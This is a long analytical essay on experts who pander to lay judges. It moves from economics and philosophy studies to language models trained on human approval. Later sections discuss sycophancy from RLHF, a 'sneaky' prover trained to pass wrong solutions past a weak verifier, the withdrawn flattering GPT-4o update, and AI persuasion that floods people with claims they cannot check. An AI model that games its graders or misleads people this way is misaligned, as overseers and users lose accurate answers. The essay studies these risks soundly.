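*The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by the same group, tested whether feedback helps people choose the better adviser. The expert was right 85 percent of the time, and the populist adviser, called the Charlatan in this study, was right on six questions out of eleven. Participants chose an adviser, learned the correct answer after each question, and could switch whenever they liked. They moved towards the expert only slowly and never completely. Choosing the wrong adviser cost participants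 about 40 percent of what they could have earned.

This result is gloomier than the one Sah and colleagues got with free feedback, probably because of the opinions people started with. Few people have firm views on what a stranger in a photograph weighs, but many have views on economic policy, and a run of correct answers has to overcome those views before it helps the expert.

### Saying "I don't know"

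Experts also have to decide what to do when they have no answer. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) quotes the basketball executive Daryl Morey on his interview for a consulting job at McKinsey. The interviewers told him he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he replied that he wasn't certain, they said clients paid too much for a consultant to be unsure.

In Backus and Little's model, a good expert learns the answer to a question if it can be answered, and otherwise learns only that it can't. A bad expert learns nothing. They show that checking whether experts' answers turn out to be correct is never enough to make experts admit ignorance.

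Suppose that half the experts are good, half the questions are answerable, and every question has a yes-or-no answer that a guesser gets right half the time. If everyone is honest, all the bad experts and half the good ones say "I don't know", so a client who hears it will put the chance that the expert is good at one third. If an expert guesses instead and is right, the client will be certain that he is good. If he is wrong, the client will know that he guessed. But a good expert with an unanswerable question has as much reason to guess as a bad expert does, so the client should still put the chance at one third. A wrong guess therefore makes the expert look no worse than admitting ignorance would, and a right one makes him look much better.

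Backus and Little propose checking whether the question could be answered. If the client later learns that it couldn't, she can conclude that an expert who answered it was a bad one, because a good expert would have known it was unanswerable. A good expert then protects his reputation by saying "I don't know", and a bad one takes a risk whenever he bluffs, since he can't tell which questions are answerable. It usually takes another expert to recognise an unanswerable question, so Backus and Little conclude that other experts may be the best managers for experts who work on hard problems.

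### Markets, rivals and other audiences

Some economists think markets correct most of this. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast’s A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that a firm full of yes-men will lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which lacks this feedback. This is plausible for a firm whose bad decisions show up in its accounts within a few years, but less so for a doctor whose unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistant infections in other people, or a mechanic who replaces a sound part, because neither bears the loss. Block's argument depends on the results coming back to whoever took the advice, and in many private markets they don't.

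Competition doesn't reliably help either. It made the sellers of advice in Radzevick and Moore's experiments more overconfident, and the Populist won because people had a choice. Competition can also fail to expose experts' errors. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025) describes a model in which an expert with the stronger reputation may deliberately contradict both her own evidence and a weaker rival, to muddy the comparison and keep her lead. She is tempted to do this when the audience is fairly unlikely to learn the truth, while the experts have more reason to report honestly when it usually does. So a layperson can't assume that two experts who disagree publicly are each saying what they think.

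Many human experts stay reasonably honest under these pressures, perhaps because their clients aren't their only audience. Backus and Little point out that academics worry a great deal about their reputations yet are often careful not to claim too much, which is consistent with being judged by colleagues who know which questions are hard. Surgeons work in front of anaesthetists and nurses, and engineers' drawings go to other engineers. These colleagues can judge quality that the client can't, and the expert needs their respect as well as the client's money. Blinding, second opinions and pay by results are deliberate attempts to provide the same kind of check. But clients can gain influence at colleagues' expense, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that making experts justify themselves to outsiders can distort their work.

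How much protection a second audience gives depends on what it sees. A tax adviser who tells a client that a holiday is a business expense has to consider that a tax inspector may read the return, whatever the client would like to hear. But if he advises the client to turn down a raise, nothing on the return will give the inspector a reason to question him.

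## What becomes of lay tests of expertise once experts adapt to them

A client who can't follow a tax adviser's reasoning can still look for signs that the adviser knows her subject. Goldman lists five kinds: her arguments, the agreement of other experts, her credentials, her interests and her track record. But if clients choose advisers by these signs, advisers gain by producing them, whether or not they have the knowledge. A sign then stays useful only if people who know the subject can produce it much more easily than people who don't.

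### The five kinds of evidence after adaptation

Judging experts by their arguments is probably the test that loses the most value. Novices can't tell whether a rebuttal is correct, so they judge it by how quickly it came and how reasonable it sounded. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that quick, reasonable-sounding rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and skill in debate, both of which an industry's paid spokesman can acquire. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

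Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all depend on the same audience. Suppose a client hopes to deduct a holiday as a business expense and thinks the odds are even that he can. He asks three advisers, each of whom would independently be right 70 percent of the time. If all three answer honestly and say yes, the chance that he can deduct it rises to about 93 percent. But if each adviser has an even chance of being someone who says yes to every client, three yeses raise it only to about 69 percent. A no from one adviser, considered alone, would be slightly stronger evidence, because only an honest adviser would say it. It would put the chance that he can't deduct the holiday at 70 percent.

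Even when experts don't pander, it is hard for outsiders to judge how independent they are. Scientists have to rely on one another, and Levy notes that co-authors typically can't replicate each other's part of the work. When climate contrarians call the scientific consensus "groupthink", an outsider would need to know the field well to judge whether its scientists defer to one another too much.

Credentials remain more reliable if the people who award them don't need the client's approval. But in a lasting dispute, both sides usually have experts with credentials. Campaigners against climate science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and set up their own institutions and prizes.

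A novice who looks for bias will find it on both sides too. Climate sceptics have financial interests, and they reply that climate scientists need grants and want prestige. Levy thinks the two sides aren't equally compromised, but that a novice who is seriously in doubt can't establish this for himself. If all the advisers have an interest in pleasing clients, looking for that bias won't help him choose between them.

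Goldman's preferred test is an expert's track record. But a repair can stop a car's rattle without having been necessary. Levy considers asking how often your friends' mechanics replace brake pads, but your friends may drive differently from you. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics. Track records therefore remain a reliable test after experts adapt to them only if someone independent checks the outcomes that matter.

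Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, calls a successful outcome that non-experts can recognise a *litmus test*. Bridge-building has one, since anyone can see whether a bridge falls down. But non-experts also choose bad litmus tests. For years the watchdog Charity Navigator rated charities mainly on how little they spent on overhead, and donors followed the ratings. Charities competed by cutting staff and administration so far that they became worse at their work. In *On "Transparency is Surveillance"*, a short summary of the paper, Nguyen admits that he used the rating for years because he knew almost nothing about charities.

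Experts can also change the job to fit the test. Health is hard to measure, but weight is easy, so a fitness coach can build an excellent record of helping people lose weight. Those people really did lose weight, but they may not be any healthier.

### Whether a layperson can look deeper

A careful novice might try to correct for this by asking whether the experts reached their agreement independently, or whether an award comes from a serious institution. Levy argues that answering these questions takes the very expertise the novice lacks. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert relies on her own judgment to settle questions in someone else's field. A virologist who decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs is usually trespassing, so her verdict deserves less trust. Levy thinks a novice who decides which side is right in a lasting dispute between experts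 does much the same thing, with less preparation.

Levy grants that people use Goldman's tests and that the tests filter out some bad advice. But he thinks people mostly use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the national academy will trust the scientists it honours, and someone who trusts a rival institute will trust that institute's scientists instead. Both have checked credentials, so checking can't explain why one of them is right. Levy would stop looking for better tests and try to improve whom people trust in the first place.

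Levy's examples come largely from lasting disputes, which makes lay tests of expertise look worse than they are. As he says, when a track record is easy to judge, people have usually judged it already and the dispute has ended. The tests may still work well enough for choosing a plumber. But if more experts learn what novices look for, more choices will become as hard as the ones in those lasting disputes.

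Novices also differ in what they look for. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare Goldman's list with Hugo Mercier's research on how people assess what others tell them. People consider arguments, past performance, majority opinion and incentives, much as Goldman recommends, but they also more readily accept claims that fit their existing views. Most philosophers have studied a novice who chooses between two experts. *Non experts* adds the case of an expert who must choose between two messages for a mixed public. The message that suits people who can follow her evidence may not persuade everyone else.

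### When experts must give reasons that laypeople can follow

If outsiders can't rely on the signs, they may ask to see the expert's reasons. Nguyen begins with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that this encourages deception. A doctor might choose a treatment on trained instinct and then record a reason that fits the official criteria. Her patient still gets the treatment she thinks best, but the recorded reason is false.

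Nguyen thinks something worse can happen even when everyone tells the truth. One of his examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, a US funding agency. Members of Congress accused it of mishandling money because plays it had funded sold few tickets. Everyone could understand ticket sales, but if the agency had answered that a play was daring or brilliant, Congress would have had no way to distinguish that judgment from favouritism.

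To see what this does to the experts, suppose that a panel can fund one of four plays (the figures are invented):

| Play | Merit out of 10, in the panel's view | Seats it will probably fill |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental piece | 9 | 20% |
| New drama | 7 | 60% |
| Revival of a classic | 5 | 80% |
| Familiar musical | 3 | 95% |

Left alone, the panel funds the experimental piece. If politicians want popular plays but never check the results, the panel can still fund that piece and write an optimistic forecast of its popularity, which is the deception O'Neill describes.

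But ticket sales are public, so if the politicians insist that a play fill at least half its seats, the panel will fund the new drama, which it expects to fill 60 percent. Nguyen calls this *limitation*. The public gets a play that the panel considers worse, yet the panel has said nothing false, since it does expect those sales and thinks the drama is the best play it can defend.

In the third case, which Nguyen calls *guidance*, the panel starts choosing plays for their ticket sales and funds the musical. It can now give its real reason in public. An investigator looking for lies would find none, because the panel no longer uses the judgment it could not explain.

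Experts can't always explain their reasoning in a way that lay people can assess. Sometimes the reasoning is fully explicit but takes training to assess, as when a statistician objects to how someone analysed a data set. Often the expert can't put the reasoning into words at all. A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance, from a baby's colour, movements and eye contact together, that it needs urgent attention. If she is allowed to act only on reasons she can spell out, she has to work more like a beginner.

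Experts can also keep following a lay test after the pressure to follow it is gone. When a magazine began to rank American law schools, administrators at first weighed their school's rank against other things they valued. Within a decade, according to research that Nguyen cites, most of them seemed to treat rank as their main goal, and they might have kept that goal even if a high rank had brought no reward.

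Nguyen deliberately picked the starkest cases, most of which involve a simple published number, so they don't show how harmful milder demands for openness are.

### Openness and a false picture of science

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, sets out and answers a different argument against openness, made by the philosopher Stephen John. John argues that people with a false picture of good scientific practice can lose trust in good scientists by seeing more of what they do. In 2009, someone published a cache of climate scientists' emails, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". This looked like fraud to many readers, but Moore says that closer inspection showed no fraud and little out of the ordinary. In John's view, the readers were comparing real scientists with a *folk philosophy of science*, a popular picture of how good scientists behave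 that is far from how they actually work.

John concludes that scientists should sometimes "well-lead" the public, guiding people to the soundest beliefs even if this means hiding complications or overstating precision.

Moore accepts that John has found a real problem, but objects mainly that well-leading works only on people who already trust the expert and don't know she is doing it. If they find out, they have a good reason to distrust her. He also compares the proposal to the paternalism of the doctors in a 1961 survey, 90 percent of whom preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. To a lay judge, an expert who exaggerates her certainty for the judge's own good sounds exactly like an adviser who does it to win business. If honest experts adopt the habit, lay judges lose one more way to tell them from self-interested ones.

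Moore adds that laypeople seldom judge alone. They rely on *trust proxies*, such as elected representatives, journalists or campaign groups, who can give a question more time than most citizens have. The climate emails led to eight investigations, including one by a committee of the British parliament, whose members could look past a first impression without becoming climate scientists. Distrust can be useful because it leads people to investigate and set up safeguards. In the AIDS epidemic, activists challenged how researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks this kind of criticism can improve the science. But proxies have to win their audience's trust, so they can pander too.

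### What transparency is good for

Nguyen still wants some transparency. Outsiders can't tell whether an arts panel has funded an unknown genius or an old friend, and requiring public reasons restrains the panel in both cases. Crude numbers can also reveal biases that experts miss in themselves. Philosophy departments used to hire largely on an intuitive sense of who was good at philosophy, which favoured white men, and simple counts were needed to demonstrate the bias. Nguyen suggests keeping experts on a leash, but "a long and loose one", with occasional checks for corruption rather than permanent investigation.

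One way to give experts more freedom is to check their results instead of their reasons. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat's argument that fund managers do better if clients look only at their yearly returns. If clients also ask for explanations, managers have an incentive to invest in whatever the clients find sensible. But checking results doesn't work when people need to act before the results are in, as with a forecast of sea levels in a hundred years.

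Experts lose little by giving public reasons when their real reasons are ones that laypeople can follow. A single calculation would persuade the man who wants to turn down his raise, and it is also his adviser's own reason for thinking he should take it. A doctor also loses little by answering to her patient about the aims of a treatment, because he knows better than she does what he wants from it. Nguyen makes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and expertise in machine learning doesn't make anyone an expert on fairness.

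### Training models to be checkable

AI developers face a similar trade-off between good answers and answers that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems. A model rewarded only for correct final answers became accurate, but people with limited time found its written solutions hard to evaluate.

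The researchers then trained for *legibility*, meaning that a reader could follow a solution well enough to spot any error. A small model, the *verifier*, stood in for the human reader, and a larger model, the *prover*, wrote the solutions. They repeated two steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using the provers' solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

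A helpful prover earned more for a correct solution that the verifier doubted than for a wrong one that the verifier fully accepted, so the verifier's approval mattered only among correct solutions. In RLHF, a convincing wrong answer can earn a higher reward than an unconvincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues could rule this out because they knew the answer to every problem. They left for later work the fields where answers aren't known.

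As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the verifier was a small model and not a person. But they became less accurate at judging the solutions of the sneaky prover, an expert that has adapted to a lay test. The verifier, by contrast, became harder to fool by training on those solutions.

Training for legibility also lowered accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the legible model's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct.

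This resembles Nguyen's limitation, if the prover stopped using methods that a weaker checker couldn't follow. But Kim and Lee mention another possible cause, which is that the prover couldn't reason before writing its checkable solution. A person who had to solve problems aloud, in sentences fit for a beginner, might also make more mistakes without knowing any less.

Kim and Lee therefore split the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and a *translator* then rewrites its solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. They tested this on 1,024 problems:

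| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

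The solver's answer was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and the translator has to argue for those answers too. On these problems it has the same task as the sneaky prover, and only a good verifier can stop it.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. In a test, 99.8 percent of translations did. By this definition, a faithful translation could still give reasons the solver never used, like the doctor who decides on instinct and then finds a reason for the form. This does little harm in mathematics, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how someone found the answer. It would matter more for medical advice, where a patient may accept a treatment for a reason that played no part in choosing it.

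## Where trained models differ from human experts who court approval

Doctors, lecturers and salesmen, like language models, depend on people who can't check their work, but there are several reasons to doubt that their record is a good guide to language models. One is that Kim and Lee could split a job between two models, train each on its own reward and count the right answers, which nobody can do with doctors. Some differences make a model more likely than a person to please its judges, and others make it less likely.

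### What the judging changes

A lecturer who wants better ratings can set an easier exam while still believing that the old one taught more. She learned what good teaching is from her own teachers and colleagues, and she keeps that knowledge whatever ratings her students give her. Nguyen was in a similar position for years, when he had to show state legislators and the public how well his philosophy department's students were doing. Legislators often ask for graduation rates and graduates' incomes, but philosophers care more about whether their students become curious and intellectually humble. After two decades of teaching, he thought he could recognise this, but he couldn't prove it to outsiders. He evidently still valued it even though the demand affected what he reported.

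Developers train a language model by *gradient descent*, a procedure that makes small changes to the model's parameters to improve its training score. The same parameters hold what the model knows and how it tends to treat people, so it has no separate professional conscience that training can't change. A model is therefore more likely to learn to please than a person who has convictions to overcome. It is also more likely to learn to correct people if the judges reward that.

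Selection and habit can change people's dispositions too. Van Zant's advisers kept exaggerating their certainty after their audience began to punish them for it, and Nguyen thinks experts can internalise the demand for public reasons until they act on no others. But a doctor who gets into the habit of prescribing antibiotics for colds also reads journals and talks to colleagues, and these continue to discourage the habit.

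Training might give a model something like a professional conscience. According to an unofficial Chinese translation of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document in which the developer describes the model's training and tests, Anthropic trains it to behave in line with the values in a written constitution. But the developer instils those values by further training, and still more training could wear them away. So the doctor and the model differ mostly in degree, except that a developer who dislikes what training has done can go back to an earlier copy of the model, which a hospital can't do with a doctor.

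### How many verdicts it takes

For one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in his career, and canvassers usually find out at once whether a request for money has succeeded. Few experts get that much feedback. A lecturer who teaches 200 students a year would collect only 6,000 rating forms in thirty years, even if every student filled one in.

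*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how a judge's traits can reach a model through the judge's scores, used 256 scored answers at each of 80 training steps. This small research run therefore involved 20,480 judgments, about twice as many as the canvasser gets in a career and about as many as the lecturer would get in a century.

The feedback a model gets is also more informative than what a human expert gets. For each question in that run, the model wrote eight answers, and the algorithm compared their scores. A doctor sees how a patient reacts to the one explanation she gave him, but not how he would have reacted to seven others.

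With so many verdicts, training can pick up preferences too slight for a person to notice. Suppose 52 percent of judges prefer an answer that opens with a compliment. In 100 verdicts, chance typically moves that share by 5 points either way, so the lecturer couldn't tell whether compliments help. In 20,480 verdicts, chance moves it by about a third of a point, so a share 2 points above an even split is unmistakable. A model can therefore learn many small ways to please that no human flatterer would discover.

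Human experts learn more from each verdict than trained models do. In Moore's weight-guessing market, advisers became more precise within eight rounds, and a single lawsuit can permanently change how a doctor practises.

A model can be trained on an enormous number of verdicts that reflect the judgments of only a few people, because another model can do the judging. The judge in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* was a model, and InstructGPT's reward model stood in for about 40 contractors. Any quirk those contractors shared counted again each time the reward model gave a score.

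### What the source knew beforehand

If a medical student writes that antibiotics cure colds, her examiner marks it wrong. By the time patients start to judge her, people who know medicine have already corrected her on many points that her patients still get wrong.

Pretraining, which has no such examiner, teaches a model to predict text. The model gets as much credit for predicting a forum post that repeats the mistake about tax brackets as for predicting a textbook that corrects it. It therefore learns how tax brackets work, what people wrongly believe about them, and how a gracious letter sounds. A tax adviser who wants to pander has to work out what her client believes, whereas the model has already been trained on text by thousands of people who share that belief.

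This makes it easier for a model to learn to inform people as well as to please them. As Burns and colleagues argue, a model that can write complicated code should already have some idea whether the code does what the user asked.

A doctor doesn't learn medicine from her patients, and a model needn't learn about tax from the people who judge its answers. Both can know more than their judges, as in economists' models of pandering, so experts and models differ less here than they first appear to. The difference may grow if future models work out things that nobody has written down, knowledge which Burns and colleagues think could be harder to bring out.

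### Who else grades the model

A licensing board can strike off a doctor even if her patients adore her. Courts, colleagues and tax inspectors have similar powers over other experts and can use them without the client's permission. A model has no licence or colleagues, but its developers can add other graders to its training, and by 2026 most published descriptions of training mentioned several.

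*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward: human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mainly in mathematics and programming, where a known solution often exists. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that another language model applies to the answer. For the man with the raise, a rubric might give a point for saying that the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, another for working out the sum, and another for tone. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposes such checklists as an alternative to training on preferences. A rubric can reward the correction even if the man would rather have the letter, as long as its writer knew about tax brackets and the grading model applies it properly.

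*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, is the clearest sign of how far developers have moved away from human verdicts. The developers use simple rules and test cases where answers are easy to check. For everything else, they have replaced the conventional reward model, which is trained on large numbers of human verdicts, with rubrics that the model itself uses to grade answers. They train the model to grade and to answer at the same time, and report needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

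Other developers combine graders differently. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using fixed rules and two kinds of reward model, along with answers by human experts as examples of good style. Its developers aim for "emotional intelligence" as well as correctness, so a pleasing manner is part of the training goal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds Kimi K2 and Qwen3 to the models whose reports suggest that developers use rubric-like criteria, but notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

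Developers still use human judgments. The translated card for Opus 4.7 says that Anthropic recruits workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still has a section on crowd workers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that AI graders are much cheaper than people, but a biased or overconfident grader distorts what the model learns, so many developers use some human supervision as an anchor.

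Some AI systems are also being judged by more expert evaluators. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off close to 500 people, most of them generalists, from the team that labelled data for its model Grok. This was a third of the team, as The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reported. According to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, the company planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of AI-written research reports, 16 people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of reports, with at least three people judging each pair.

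But a master's degree doesn't make someone an expert on every report they read. Those judges picked the report they preferred overall, considering things like usefulness and coherence. All three could easily have missed a false claim outside their fields.

Developers can also choose their judges, which doctors can't do with their patients. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT by comparing their judgments with the researchers', and tended to reject those who agreed less than 75 percent of the time. This screening excludes careless judges but doesn't catch mistakes that judges share with the researchers. Outsiders often can't tell how consistent the remaining judges were, because most major RLHF papers don't report how often the judges agreed with one another, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human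 Feedback* (2026).

No published figure shows how much training still relies on lay verdicts. *DeepSeek-V4* shows that developers can now train a large model with very few direct verdicts from people of any kind, though OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to use them for some purposes. Lay taste can also enter indirectly, through whoever writes the rubrics and through grading models, which learn what a good answer looks like from human text and often from human verdicts. When a model grades itself, as DeepSeek's does, the grades don't come from uninformed evaluators, but they aren't an independent check on its work either.

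### When the graders disagree

OpenAI has described what happened when one kind of grader gained influence over the others in training GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It said that an April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it also said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI withdrew the new version because it was too flattering.

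A small change in weight can have this effect. Suppose the users' ratings favour the refusal letter by one point and the main signal favours the correction by one point. The starting model writes the letter 40 percent of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.25. If the main signal counts for 60 percent of the reward, the correction leads by 0.2 points, and training reduces the share of letters to 23 percent. If the main signal counts for only 40 percent and the users' ratings stay the same, the letter leads by 0.2 points and its share rises to 60 percent.

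The update changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT remembered its users, and OpenAI said only that each change may have contributed, so the update is weak evidence about how much the ratings did by themselves. But it does show that a model's second audience is less independent than a doctor's. Expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, and OpenAI released the update anyway. A licensing board doesn't get its authority from the hospital, whereas a model's other graders have only as much influence as the developer gives them. They can make the model much less likely to court approval, but only while the developer wants them to.

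### One source for everyone

Different tax advisers in a town make different mistakes. If one adviser in ten believes the mistake about tax brackets, and they formed their views independently, a client who consults two of them has a one in a hundred chance of hearing it from both. If a single model has a one in ten chance of having picked up the mistake, a client who asks it twice has about a one in ten chance of hearing it both times, so asking the model again doesn't provide a second opinion.

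Asking a rival model may not provide much of a second opinion, because there are only a few leading developers and their models learn from similar text. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A developer can further reduce the variety among its own models. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models and then teaches one model to reproduce what they do, so users never see the specialists disagree.

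A sycophantic model gives different people different answers. One man may get advice to turn down his raise, while his better-informed colleague gets advice to take it. All users tend to hear their own opinions back. They could discover this by comparing answers, but most people have no reason to.

Having fewer sources of advice doesn't clearly make each of them more eager to please. Among human sellers of advice, competition made overconfidence worse. Developers also compete for users who can leave, so they face much the same temptation as a human adviser with many competitors. The main difference is the scale of the harm. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so a bad habit in a popular model reaches many people on the same day. A correction can reach them just as quickly. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it corrected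 every copy of the model at once, which no medical association has been able to do with its members.

### Models that out-argue experts

How much undeserved approval an expert can win depends partly on how well he argues. To compare models with people, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 participants held text conversations with either a person or an AI system and weren't told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change with that in a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

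To find people who could win, the researchers recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could earn up to £1,000 for being the most persuasive. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

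| Human persuaders | How far they moved people | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

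The last lead is measured against the AI systems' results in the second experiment only, and the others are measured against their results in all three. The coached debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and no individual was reliably better than the AI average.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one.

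The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People whose partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect him of making things up (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants faced a new claim about every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims that quickly, even if they know the subject. If training has taught a model to give pleasing but wrong answers, it can defend them with more arguments than any human spokesman could type.

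In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the persuasion took place in writing between strangers, so a doctor whom a patient has known for years may be more persuasive than the debaters were.

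Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, so the experiments show what models can do but not how training on approval affects their behavior. Persuasive skill could even reduce pandering. A doctor gives in to a patient partly because she expects to lose him if she doesn't, but a source that can win over people who disagree has less to lose by disagreeing with them. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In the charity experiment, people also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so it could argue with people and still be liked.

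A more persuasive source has less need to pander to a judge, but the judge will find its mistakes harder to catch. The net effect on a model in training depends on whether someone else checks the claims that the judge can't.

### Tests that no doctor could take

Researchers sometimes send actors with scripted symptoms to see what doctors prescribe. But they can't send the same actor back to the same doctor with the same cold symptoms and a different opinion about antibiotics, because the doctor would remember him. A model can answer without access to earlier conversations, so anyone can test whether it is a flatterer or a simulator by repeating a question and changing only the opinion in it.

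Researchers can also train copies of one model in different ways. *ReCrit* (2026) compares training methods by how well a model answers scientific questions after someone has criticised its first answer. Before the extra training, a model with about 4 billion parameters was right 38.2 percent of the time. Four existing methods raised this to between 39.1 and 41.7 percent, and the new method raised it to 51.5 percent.

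The first answers alone wouldn't have shown this, because a model can start with more right answers and still gain nothing from criticism if it abandons right answers as often as it corrects wrong ones. Researchers can't run the same comparison on a doctor, because she would have to go through medical school five times, each time with no memory of the last.

Similarly, Wen and colleagues were able to have people judge one model's work before and after RLHF. Researchers can also search a model's internals for answers it doesn't give, although results so far are mixed.

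All this makes a model's tendency to please easier to detect and correct, but only for people with access. Anyone can vary the question, but only the developer can retrain a model it hasn't released, or leave out one reward to see what changes. The same tools can also make a model more pleasing. OpenAI tests new versions on small groups of users and compares their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the product. A doctor who wanted to flatter her patients wouldn't ordinarily have such data.

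### Which lessons carry over

Of the human studies, those about judges apply best to trained models, because the judges are still people. Participants in Alysandratos and colleagues' experiments chose the adviser who agreed with them, even though that adviser was a computer program with no personal manner. The weakness was in the judges, and there is no reason to expect them to lose it when the program is a language model.

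Human experts and trained models also drift in the same direction. When judges share a leaning towards the wrong answer, fees, promotions and training scores all favour that answer, provided the expert or model can produce it and no other grader outweighs the judges.

The size of the drift in human experts can't be used to predict its size in trained models, which has to be measured on the models themselves. The patients' ratings that Martinez and colleagues examined may indicate how strongly patients lean towards antibiotics, but a model trained on such ratings could end up prescribing them slightly more often than before or almost always. As the earlier calculations showed, the result depends on the optimization pressure and on where the model started. Adding other graders widens the range further.

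The adviser in the economists' models knows better but panders because she calculates that honesty would lose her a client. A trained model can acquire the same habit without calculating anything, as the discussion of Turner's objection showed. So a model with no desire for approval may still pander, and its pandering doesn't show that it has such a desire.

Remedies for human experts are what transfer least well to trained models. Ending the reward may stop a paid witness from slanting her testimony, but it doesn't undo a model's training. A second opinion protects a patient because the second doctor trained elsewhere and makes different mistakes, and asking the same model again doesn't provide that independence. Fines and the fear of disgrace work on people who expect to face the consequences, so with a model they can work only on its developer. The developer can also do things that no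 professional body can, such as changing how much each grader's judgments count or restoring an earlier version of the model.

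## Do lay judges reward pleasing over informing?

The argument that training on approval produces a flatterer assumes that judges tend to prefer the pleasing answer on at least some questions. Researchers can check this without training a model by using the large collections of preference comparisons that developers and academics have published. If judges reward flattery, the answers they chose should flatter more than the answers they rejected.

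### An early test on 15,000 verdicts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the crowdworker's choice:

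$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}$$

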